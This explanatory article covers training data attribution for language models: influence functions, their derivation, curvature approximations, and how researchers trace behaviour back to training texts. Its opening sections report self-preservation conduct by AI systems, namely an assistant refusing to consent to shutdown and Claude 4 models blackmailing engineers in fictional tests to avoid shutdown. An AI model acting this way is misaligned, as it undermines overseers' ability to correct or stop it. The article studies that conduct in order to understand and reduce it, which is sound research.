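# Training data attribution for language models: influence functions, their cost and syntactic bias

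## What training data attribution tries to measure

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. It applies to machine learning in general, but most current work concerns large language models. The best-studied tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. The formula comes from robust statistics in the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, scaled it up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

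In one of their test cases, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant replies that it does not consent and would prefer to continue existing and learning. The model may have reproduced a similar passage from its training text, or it may have picked up the pattern from a good deal of science fiction in which computers plead for their lives, without copying any sentence. The output alone is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the study, explains how attribution could help decide between them. If the model were splicing passages together, the most influential texts should express nearly the same thought as the response. If those texts resemble the response only in theme, that would suggest the model has learned something more abstract.

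A version of this question later arose when Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the later stages of training had encouraged the behaviour or had only failed to correct expectations the model had learned from its original training text. They settled on the second explanation and thought science fiction was the most likely source of those expectations. As evidence, they reported that further training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of bad behaviour. This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which old texts produced it, which is what attribution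 tries to do.

### The vocabulary of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. A training example is one stretch of text from the training data.

The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. Each token adds to the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it when predicting the next token. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.7, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

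The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a few examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An example's gradient therefore shows approximately how training on that example changes the model, which is why many attribution methods start from gradients.

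Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves as its developers would like. In the shutdown case, the assistant that declined to consent was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models. Their results are evidence about which pretraining texts make such an answer more likely, but not about what fine-tuning added.

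Attribution also requires expressing the behaviour as a number. This is usually the log-probability that the model assigns to a response given a prompt. The prompt and the response to be traced are together called a query. A training text supports the response if training on it raised this log-probability. Because the measure covers only one wording, a refusal phrased differently would be a different query and might have a different list of influential texts.

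### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct definition of a contribution is counterfactual. Train the model on all the data and measure the behaviour. Then delete one example, train again from the start, and measure again. The change is the leave-one-out effect of that example. Write f for the measurement, θ for the parameters after training on everything, and θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything except example z:

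leave-one-out effect of z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

If f is the log-probability of the response, a negative result means that the response became less likely without z, so z had supported it.

Nobody can compute this for every example, because each one needs a separate training run. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored about five million training sentences for models that are tiny by current standards. Measuring each sentence's effect directly would have taken about five million training runs. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues put the cost of pretraining a large model in the millions of dollars. At that price, leaving out each document in turn from a collection of only a million would cost more than a trillion dollars.

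The leave-one-out effect has two problems besides the cost of measuring it. First, training involves chance, for example in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The effect of one document among millions can easily be smaller than that difference. Second, the leave-one-out effect can miss the influence of a group of examples. If the data contain three copies of the same speech, deleting one changes almost nothing because the other two remain, so each copy gets an effect near zero even if the speech is the whole source of the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues cite both problems as reasons why researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target, even for a method that could compute it exactly.

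Attribution methods can also estimate different counterfactuals. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are distinct interventions, and that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, cautiously interprets its scores as describing how the model responds when a sentence gets more weight, not as directly predicting what retraining without the sentence would do.

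All of these are questions about what shaped the model. "Attribution" can also mean finding sources that support what a model has said. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. An encyclopedia entry corroborates the statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland even if the model never trained on that entry. The two kinds of attribution are easy to confuse, partly because work on fact-checking and work on tracing facts to training data share test sets and measures.

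### Three families of method

Retraining on subsets stays closest to the definition. A researcher trains many models, each on a random part of the data, and compares the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. Each run therefore provides information about every example. One variant, the datamodel, fits a simple predictor of the retrained model's output from the list of included examples. Another, the Shapley value, averages the gain from adding an example to many subsets. The main assumption, which is fairly mild, is that what holds on average across partial datasets also holds for the model trained on all the data. The method measures the effects of real retraining, but it still requires many training runs.

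Gradient-based methods work from an already trained model. The simplest, gradient similarity, compares an example's gradient with the query's gradient. It assumes that if both push the parameters in the same direction, training on the example made the response more likely. Influence functions add a correction for the curvature of the loss. These methods assume that gradients measured at or near the end of training can predict what a new training run would do, which is a strong assumption for neural networks.

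Similarity methods rank training examples by their resemblance to the query instead of estimating the counterfactual. They may compare the words, the model's internal states as it processes each text, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It doesn't use the model, so a query gets the same ranking whichever model produced the response. All similarity methods rely on the assumption that the texts resembling an output are the ones that produced it. This is often a reasonable guess, since a model trained to predict text picks up phrases from the documents that contain them.

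The families disagree a good deal. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve gradient-based and similarity methods on 35 fine-tuned models. One test used the scores that one method gave to two documents to predict which of the two another method would rank higher, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods drew on the same source of information. Among the other pairs, only those that matched a word-based method with an embedding-based one got above 65 per cent. A word search takes little computation, but it is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient method. The study left out retraining because it would take too much computation, so the comparison does not show which methods are right.

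### What attribution is for

Developers want attribution for debugging, to find the training examples behind a wrong or strange output. They also want it for removing harmful data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of seven and eight billion parameters on datasets made up of half benign examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice. For each of several attribution methods, they ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained, which substantially weakened the harmful trait.

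Pretraining data are harder to clean this way. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to reduce toxic output in a small pretrained model. Deleting the top-scoring tenth of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half of them cut it by a third but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores turned out to depend partly on shared function words, such as "the" and "of".

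Researchers also use attribution to study generalisation, as in the shutdown case, and some hope to use it to credit or pay the people whose work a model learned from. Payment is probably the most demanding use, because a writer's fee would depend on the score of that writer's own text, whereas someone who is debugging can read twenty top-ranked texts and ignore the irrelevant ones. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame if the scores identify the wrong data.

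### Words, grammar and meaning

Two texts can resemble each other in several ways. Take the sentence "The captain refused to leave the ship" and three variants:

- Same words: "The ship's owners refused the captain leave."
- Same grammar: "The farmer promised to sell the horse."
- Similar meaning: "Nobody could persuade the skipper to abandon his vessel."

The variant with the same words is about a holiday, but BM25 would still rank it far above the one about the skipper, which shares only "the" and "to" with the original. This sharing of words or tokens is called lexical overlap.

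In linguistics, syntax means grammar, so a "syntactic" bias ought to favour text that shares the query's grammar, like the sentence about the farmer. Attribution papers rarely use the word that way. Kowal and colleagues object that attribution from a single query favours syntactic over semantic similarity, but they write "syntactic or lexical" as if the two were the same, and the evidence they cite is mostly about words. Other authors use "syntactic" to mean format, which is neither vocabulary nor grammar in the linguist's sense. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, posed the same questions in different answer formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice. Gradients from different tasks in the same format were alike, while gradients from the same task in different kinds of format were not.

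Some research does study grammar itself. Sindlinger and colleagues tested, among other things, whether influence functions find the training sentences that teach a model to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". Even there, the grammar depends on particular words, so it is hard to separate the grammar from the words.

### Three claims about syntactic bias

The charge of syntactic bias bundles together three claims:

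1. The training examples that influence functions rank highest share words with the query.
2. Plain word matching finds the documents that support a fact better than influence functions do.
3. The words that the top-ranked examples share with the query are not what caused the behaviour.

Kowal and colleagues infer a bias in influence-based methods from findings that use different measures of attribution, all cited in one paragraph. They cite Han and colleagues for the finding that test inputs share many words with their most influential examples, Akyürek and colleagues for the finding that BM25 rivals or beats influence-based methods at retrieving facts, and Li and colleagues for the finding that large influence scores can accompany negligible changes in behaviour.

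Each claim needs different evidence. Counting shared words shows whether top-ranked examples overlap with the query, but the count means little without a baseline because any two texts on the same subject share vocabulary. Comparing an attribution method with word matching requires a retrieval test, in which the supporting documents are known in advance and a good method should rank them first. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes such tests from those that retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predicted the results. A causal claim needs the second kind of test, which changes the data, retrains the model and measures the effect on its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the training data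 of large language models.

Only the claim about causes implies that influence functions misidentify where a behaviour came from. Suppose a small model produces the phrase "continue existing" because it saw that phrase many times in training. A ranking full of texts that contain the phrase is then correct, and it looks shallow because the model's behaviour is shallow. A method's success at finding documents that state a fact is also weak evidence that it finds causes. A model may have learned to connect Warsaw with Poland from thousands of news items that never mention a capital, and Matlin and colleagues note that influential examples often support an answer indirectly like this.

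The first two claims are in slight tension. If influence functions only matched words, they should find supporting documents about as well as BM25 does. Where BM25 clearly finds them better, influence functions must depend on something other than matching words, or at least on different words from those BM25 matches.

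## How an influence function estimates the effect of one example

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example by treating the example's weight in the training loss as continuously adjustable. It calculates how fast the trained parameters would change as that weight changed, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero, which corresponds to deletion.

### Reweighting one example

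Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on example z. Now give one example z some extra weight ε. The best parameters then depend on ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is θ*. Every example already has weight 1/N in J, so setting ε = 1/N adds a second copy of z, and setting ε = −1/N cancels z and leaves only the loss on the other examples. That loss is still divided by N instead of N − 1, but rescaling a loss doesn't change where its minimum is.

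The rate at which θ(ε) changes follows in four steps:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε: ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε. Because θ(ε) itself moves, second derivatives appear: [∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Set ε = 0. The matrix ∇²J(θ*) is the Hessian H, which holds the second derivatives of the training loss and describes its curvature. The equation becomes H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0.
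4. Solve for the rate: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

If H has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) exists and changes smoothly near ε = 0.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) points in the direction that raises the loss on z. Extra weight on z should lower that loss, so the formula has a minus sign. The inverse Hessian then scales the movement in each direction. Where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would quickly worsen the predictions on other examples, so the parameters move little. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this as the "resistance" of the other training points. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same gradient component moves the parameters a hundred times as far in the second direction.

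The last step is to translate the movement of the parameters into a change in behaviour. Let f be the measurement of the query, such as the log-probability of a response. By the chain rule:

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. This is the influence score of z for the query. Multiplying it by −1/N gives the estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

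f(θ₋z) − f(θ*) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Papers use different sign conventions for the influence score. If f is a log-probability, a positive score means that extra weight on z makes the response more likely. If f is the loss on the query, as in Koh and Liang's version, a helpful example has a negative score because it lowers the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues also measure the loss, but they drop the minus sign because they estimate the effect of taking weight away, so a helpful example has a positive score. The convention affects only which end of the ranking holds the helpful examples.

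### A worked example

In a simple example, the model is a single number θ, the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. At that point, the gradient of the loss on the number 10 is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. Adding weight to the 10 therefore moves θ towards 10 at a rate of 6 per unit of added weight.

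Removing the 10 means setting ε = −1/4, so the predicted change in θ is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

Suppose instead that the query is the number 3 and f is the loss on it. At θ = 4 this loss is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The influence score of the 10 is 1 × 6 = 6, and the predicted change in the loss is again −1.5. The true change is 0, because θ moves from 4 to 2 and both values are 1 away from 3.

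Both estimates are much more accurate when the data contain 25 copies of each number. The mean is still 4, but removing one 10 now corresponds to ε = −1/100.

| What leaves the data | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Predicted change in query loss | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only 10 among 4 numbers | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| One 10 among 100 numbers | −0.06 | −0.0606 | −0.06 | −0.0588 |

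The estimate for θ falls short because it doesn't account for the curvature lost when the 10 is removed. The exact answer is θ(ε) = 4 + 6ε/(1 + ε), but the influence function includes only the 6ε, without the denominator. At ε = −1/4 the denominator is 3/4, so the exact change is −2, while the influence function gives −1.5. A Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the remaining data instead of all the data, gives exactly −2. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), a Newton step is generally much more accurate than an influence function, but it requires inverting another Hessian for each new set of removed examples.

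The loss estimate has another source of error, which would remain even if the estimate of θ were perfect. As θ falls from 4 to 2, the query loss drops to zero at θ = 3 and then rises back to 0.5. A straight line drawn from the starting slope doesn't capture that rise and predicts a loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared error.

Influence estimates also add up, so the predicted change in θ from removing all 25 copies of the 10 is 25 × (−0.06) = −1.5. The true change is −2, just as with four numbers. A large dataset therefore makes the estimate more accurate only if the removed examples supply a small share of the curvature. Each number here supplies an equal share, but in a model with many parameters, one document may be almost the only one that constrains some direction, perhaps because no other document mentions a certain name. Removing it would then remove most of the curvature in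 that direction, however large the corpus. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which influence functions seem to capture how a model changes qualitatively but often underestimate the size of the change, especially in high dimensions.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

In the worked example, the influence of a number z on the mean is z − 4. This has no upper limit, so one badly recorded measurement can shift the mean by any amount. Statisticians in the 1970s wanted to compare estimates by how well they withstand such errors. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data. He applied it to estimators including trimmed means, which discard extreme values before averaging. Jaeckel had described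 a closely related derivative, the "infinitesimal jackknife", in 1972. Cook and Weisberg then used influence to find the observations that dominate a regression, in cases as small as 24 observations and 10 parameters.

Koh and Liang made the calculation feasible for larger models by computing the effect of the inverse Hessian without constructing the matrix. In one demonstration, they traced an error they had deliberately caused. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Only 24 patients in the data were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The classifier then misclassified many children in the test data. For a randomly chosen one of these children, the four training children were 30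 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children had pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth had pushed against it.

The derivation applies directly to that classifier because it was a logistic regression, whose training loss has a single minimum when the loss includes a suitable penalty on large parameters.

### What goes wrong in neural networks

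Training a neural network may have many equally good end points. It usually stops before reaching any of them, and the loss may curve downwards where it stops. A model with two parameters, a and b, can show all three problems if it predicts the product ab and is trained on one example with target 6 and loss ½(ab − 6)².

The model fits the example perfectly at a = 2 and b = 3, at a = 1 and b = 6, and everywhere else on the curve ab = 6. Moving along that curve leaves the loss at zero, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. At a = 2 and b = 3, the Hessian has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). Its determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

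Real networks have many such flat directions. The eigenvalues of a Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) reports that in networks with more parameters than the data can determine, many eigenvalues are numerically indistinguishable from zero and only a handful are clearly different from it. Where training ends up along the flat directions depends on where it started, which is one reason two runs on the same data differ. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) call the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters the warm-start gap.

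Suppose that training stops early, at a = 1 and b = 1. The model predicts 1 instead of 6, and the gradient is −5 for each parameter, but the derivation assumed a gradient of zero. If a researcher deletes an example from a larger dataset and resumes training from such a point, much of the resulting change would have happened without the deletion, simply from training longer. Koh and Liang show that the influence function can still rank examples in this situation if the parameters are close to a minimum. A Newton step after reweighting z is then approximately the sum of a movement that is the same whichever example is reweighted and a movement that the influence function captures.

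Negative curvature causes a worse error. At a = 1 and b = 1, the Hessian has rows (1, −4) and (−4, 1), and the curvature is −3 along the direction that raises a and b together. Extra weight on the example should raise both parameters, because that moves the prediction ab closer to its target of 6. But the influence function divides by −3 and gives a rate of −5/3 for each parameter, which would move the prediction further from the target. This happens because the formula finds a point where the gradient is zero, and along this direction that point is a maximum of the loss.

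The amount of negative curvature measured in a language model depends partly on the text used to measure it. *HessFormer* (2025) reports tests on Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. Negative eigenvalues disappeared when the calculation used a larger sample of Pythia's own training data. On a dataset that the model had not trained on, a larger sample did not remove the large negative eigenvalues. A researcher who has to guess at a model's training data may therefore find negative curvature that a larger sample does not remove.

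### Damping

The standard remedy for flat directions is damping, which replaces the Hessian H with H + λI, where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. This raises the curvature by λ in every direction, so a curvature of zero becomes λ and the matrix has an inverse.

Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues show that a damped influence function gives the parameters' response under a different training loss, one with the added penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖². This penalty keeps the new parameters θ near the trained parameters θ*. With λ = 0.5 in the worked example, the influence of the 10 on θ drops from 6 to 6/1.5 = 4, and the predicted effect of removing it shrinks from −1.5 to −1, further from the true effect of −2.

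This penalty acts much like a limit on the number of training steps, as Bae and colleagues note. If gradient descent starts at θ = 4 with slight extra weight on the 10 and a step size of 0.1, θ moves by 3.9 per unit of extra weight after ten steps, close to the damped value of 4, and by 5.97 after fifty. A damped score can therefore represent the effect of a short period of further training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) offers another interpretation, in which a probability distribution over nearby parameters replaces the single trained model and λ describes how tightly that distribution is concentrated around the trained values.

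The size of λ can change the ranking. Suppose a query's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, with curvature 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Example A has a gradient of 3 in the first direction only, and example B has a gradient of 1 in the second only. Without damping, the scores have sizes 3/10 = 0.3 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B, so B ranks first. With λ = 100, they are about 0.027 and 0.010, so A ranks first. As λ grows, curvature matters less, and the ranking eventually matches the one from gradient similarity. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data for controlling a model's internal activations, compares influence scores with gradient similarity to isolate what the curvature correction adds.

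Damping can also remove negative curvature, but only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. In the two-parameter model, λ would have to be more than 3, which is larger than most of the curvature the Hessian was meant to contribute.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

A better remedy for negative curvature is to leave out the part of the Hessian that produces it. The loss depends on the parameters through the model's output, so its curvature has two sources. The loss may curve as the output changes, and the output may curve as the parameters change. For the two-parameter model at a = 1 and b = 1, the Hessian splits like this:

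- The curvature of the loss contributes a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1).
- The curvature of the output ab contributes a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), multiplied by the prediction error of 1 − 6 = −5.

The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) says that Gauss-Newton "drops the residual-weighted curvature of the model output", where the residual is the prediction error. The dropped term is zero if the output is a linear function of the parameters or if the model makes no errors.

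For a network with many outputs, the definition is:

G = (1/N) × [J₁ᵀH₁J₁ + … + J_NᵀH_NJ_N]

Jᵢ is a matrix that records how each output on example i changes with each parameter, and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. In a language model the outputs are logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The loss from the previous section, the negative log-probability, never curves downwards as a function of the logits. G therefore has no negative curvature either. It can still have zero curvature, so researchers add damping, and the formula becomes:

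dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Here θˢ is the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. In the two-parameter model, G has curvature 2 along the direction that raises a and b together. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 5/2.5 = 2 for each parameter, so extra weight on the example now raises both, as it should. Grosse and colleagues used this damped Gauss-Newton version for their language models, with a further approximation because a matrix with billions of rows is too large to invert directly.

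### The proximal Bregman response function

The repaired formula looks like an approximation to the original one. Bae and colleagues found a training problem for which it is the exact derivative, and called the solution to that problem the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With ε as added weight, it is:

θˢ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

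In this formula h(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on input xᵢ. The three terms do the following:

- **Keep the predictions.** The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the new output on each training example has moved from the output of the trained model. The sum covers the whole training set.
- **Respond to the example.** The term ε L(z, θ) puts extra weight on the loss for z, or takes weight away when ε is negative.
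- **Keep the parameters.** The final term, which is the damping penalty again, charges for distance from θˢ.

The Bregman divergence comes from the loss itself. Draw the tangent to the loss curve at the old output ŷˢ. The divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at the new output ŷ:

Dᵢ(ŷ, ŷˢ) = Lᵢ(ŷ) − Lᵢ(ŷˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(ŷˢ)ᵀ(ŷ − ŷˢ)

For squared error, the divergence is ½(ŷ − ŷˢ)². For a language model, it measures how much the predicted probabilities have changed. In both cases, using it amounts to replacing the correct answers in the training data with the trained model's own predictions. For example, the two-parameter model at a = 1 and b = 1 predicts 1, so the target in the divergence term would be 1, while the target in the reweighted term would still be 6.

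This substitution solves the problem of early stopping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the divergence and the damping penalty are both zero at the trained parameters. Neither can be negative, so θˢ is the minimum when ε = 0, however badly it fits the real data. The substitution also explains why the Gauss-Newton Hessian appears. The omitted part of the curvature was proportional to the prediction error, which is zero when the targets are the model's own predictions. Repeating the four steps of the derivation on the new training problem gives −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ) without omitting any of the curvature.

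The PBRF differs from the leave-one-out effect, which compares the model with one trained from scratch without z. The PBRF measures how the existing model would adjust to a different weight on z while staying close to its current predictions and parameters.

Bae and colleagues measured how much of the mismatch with retraining comes from this change. They trained several kinds of small network and deleted one random example at a time. The PBRF differs from the leave-one-out effect because it starts from the trained parameters, penalises distance from them, and ignores the effect of longer training. The computed estimate differs from the PBRF because it uses a straight-line approximation and inverts the matrix only approximately. The first three differences accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, and for most networks the two approximation errors were at least ten times smaller. In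 a small language model, stopping training early contributed most. Across five networks that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

These numbers show that influence functions approximate the PBRF well, at least in small networks, but not that the PBRF is the right thing to estimate. Bae and colleagues argue that it often is, since a developer looking for mislabelled examples doesn't need the exact result of retraining and has no interest in the effect of training for longer. Grosse and colleagues are more guarded, and expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training because it describes only small changes around the finished model. They checked their estimates against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

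Influence functions can also be derived from unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in an example's weight would alter each step of a particular training run, and so the final parameters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the run settles into a local minimum, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function, calculated only in the directions where the loss curves, plus some movement along the flat directions. If the run settles at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, the estimate grows without limit. The proof does not need a unique optimum, but it does need step sizes that shrink on a suitable schedule, enough training to converge, and an example whose gradient has no component along the flat directions. In a small regression task, the correlation between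 unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 90 per cent late in training. The theorem gives a stronger reason than the original derivation to use influence functions to approximate retraining, but it does not apply to a language model whose training stops well short of convergence.

For the assistant that declined to be shut down, a high score for a science fiction passage therefore indicates only that giving the passage slightly more weight in training would make the refusal more likely, if the model's other predictions stayed roughly the same.

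## Approximating the inverse Hessian

The influence formula for neural networks requires the inverse of G + λI, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill almost 200 million one-terabyte drives. Standard methods of inverting a matrix take a number of operations proportional to the cube of its width, which here is about 3 × 10²⁹. Practical methods therefore never construct the full matrix.

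### One product per query

An influence score doesn't need the inverse itself, only its product with a vector. Write q for the query's gradient ∇f(θˢ). The score of example z is:

−qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Working from the right, a researcher would have to multiply the inverse by the gradient of every training example in turn. Working from the left takes only one such product:

v = (G + λI)⁻¹ q

The score of each example is then −vᵀ∇L(z, θˢ), a dot product. Both orders give the same score because the matrix is symmetric. With one query and ten million candidate texts, the first order takes ten million inverse products and the second takes one. Grosse and colleagues consider this one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining. The gradients of the ten million texts must still be computed, whichever approximation of the inverse is used.

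### LiSSA

Koh and Liang computed v with LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Multiplying G by a vector is far easier than inverting G, because software can compute the product for roughly the cost of a gradient without working out any individual entry of G. LiSSA turns many of these easy products into the hard one. It starts from r₀ = q and repeats this step:

rⱼ = q + rⱼ₋₁ − α(G̃ + λI) rⱼ₋₁

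G̃ is an estimate of G from a small random batch of training data, and α is a constant that keeps the iteration from diverging. Once r stops changing, the formula reduces to q = α(G + λI)r, so αr is the vector v.

The number of steps LiSSA needs depends on how widely the curvatures differ. Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, damping included, and q is 1 in both. The correct answers are 1 and 100. With α = 1, LiSSA's estimate for the first direction is correct from the start, but its estimate for the second is only 10.5 after ten steps, 64 after a hundred and 99 after five hundred. A larger α would speed up convergence in the second direction, but an α above 2 would make the estimate for the first grow without limit.

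LiSSA often takes thousands of steps to produce accurate results for neural networks, and it has to start again for every query. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues report that before their work, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

### K-FAC

Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) replaces G with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. The method relies on a pattern in the gradients of a neural network's layers.

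A layer multiplies an input vector u by a matrix of weights W. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to W for a single token is δuᵀ. For instance, the entry for the weight connecting input 3 to output 7 is u₃ × δ₇. Two short vectors, u and δ, therefore determine the gradient of millions of weights.

In a language model, G is the average outer product of each such gradient with itself, provided the gradients are computed using next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions rather than taken from the text. K-FAC estimates this average under two independence assumptions.

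The first is that different layers are independent, so K-FAC sets to zero every entry of G that links weights in different layers. In the earlier model that predicts ab, suppose a and b belong to different layers. At a = 1 and b = 1, both rows of G are (1, 1), and with λ = 0.5 the influence function moves each parameter at a rate of 2. Without the links between layers, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rate rises to 5/1.5 ≈ 3.3. Each parameter now moves as if the other were fixed, so together they move too far. But the influence score also becomes a sum with one term per layer, so researchers can see how much each layer contributes.

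The second assumption is that a layer's inputs u are independent of its output gradients δ. For a single weight, the true curvature is the average of u²δ², but K-FAC multiplies the average of u² by the average of δ². If u² and δ² are both 4 on half the tokens and both 0 on the other half, the true curvature is 8, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4. If δ² is instead 4 on the half where u² is 0, and 0 on the rest, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

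With both assumptions, each layer's part of G becomes A ⊗ S, where A is the average of uuᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of A by the whole of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so K-FAC only has to invert the two small matrices. Before damping is added, the layer's part of v is S⁻¹VA⁻¹, where V is the layer's part of q arranged in the same shape as W.

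A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights. Its part of G has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, and inverting it directly would take about 3 × 10²³ operations. Inverting A and S takes about 4.5 × 10¹² operations and is done only once per model. After that, the product for each query takes about as much computation as passing 20,000 tokens through the layer.

### EK-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one again. George and colleagues introduced it in 2018, also for training, and Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions. For each layer, it works as follows:

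1. Estimate A and S, as in K-FAC.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix, and store them in the matrices Q_A and Q_S. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from S, defines a direction in the space of the layer's weights.
3. Go through the data again, calculate each gradient's component along every direction, and average the squares. These averages are the corrected curvatures Λ.
4. For each query, convert V to these directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus λ, and convert back:

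Q_S [(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ

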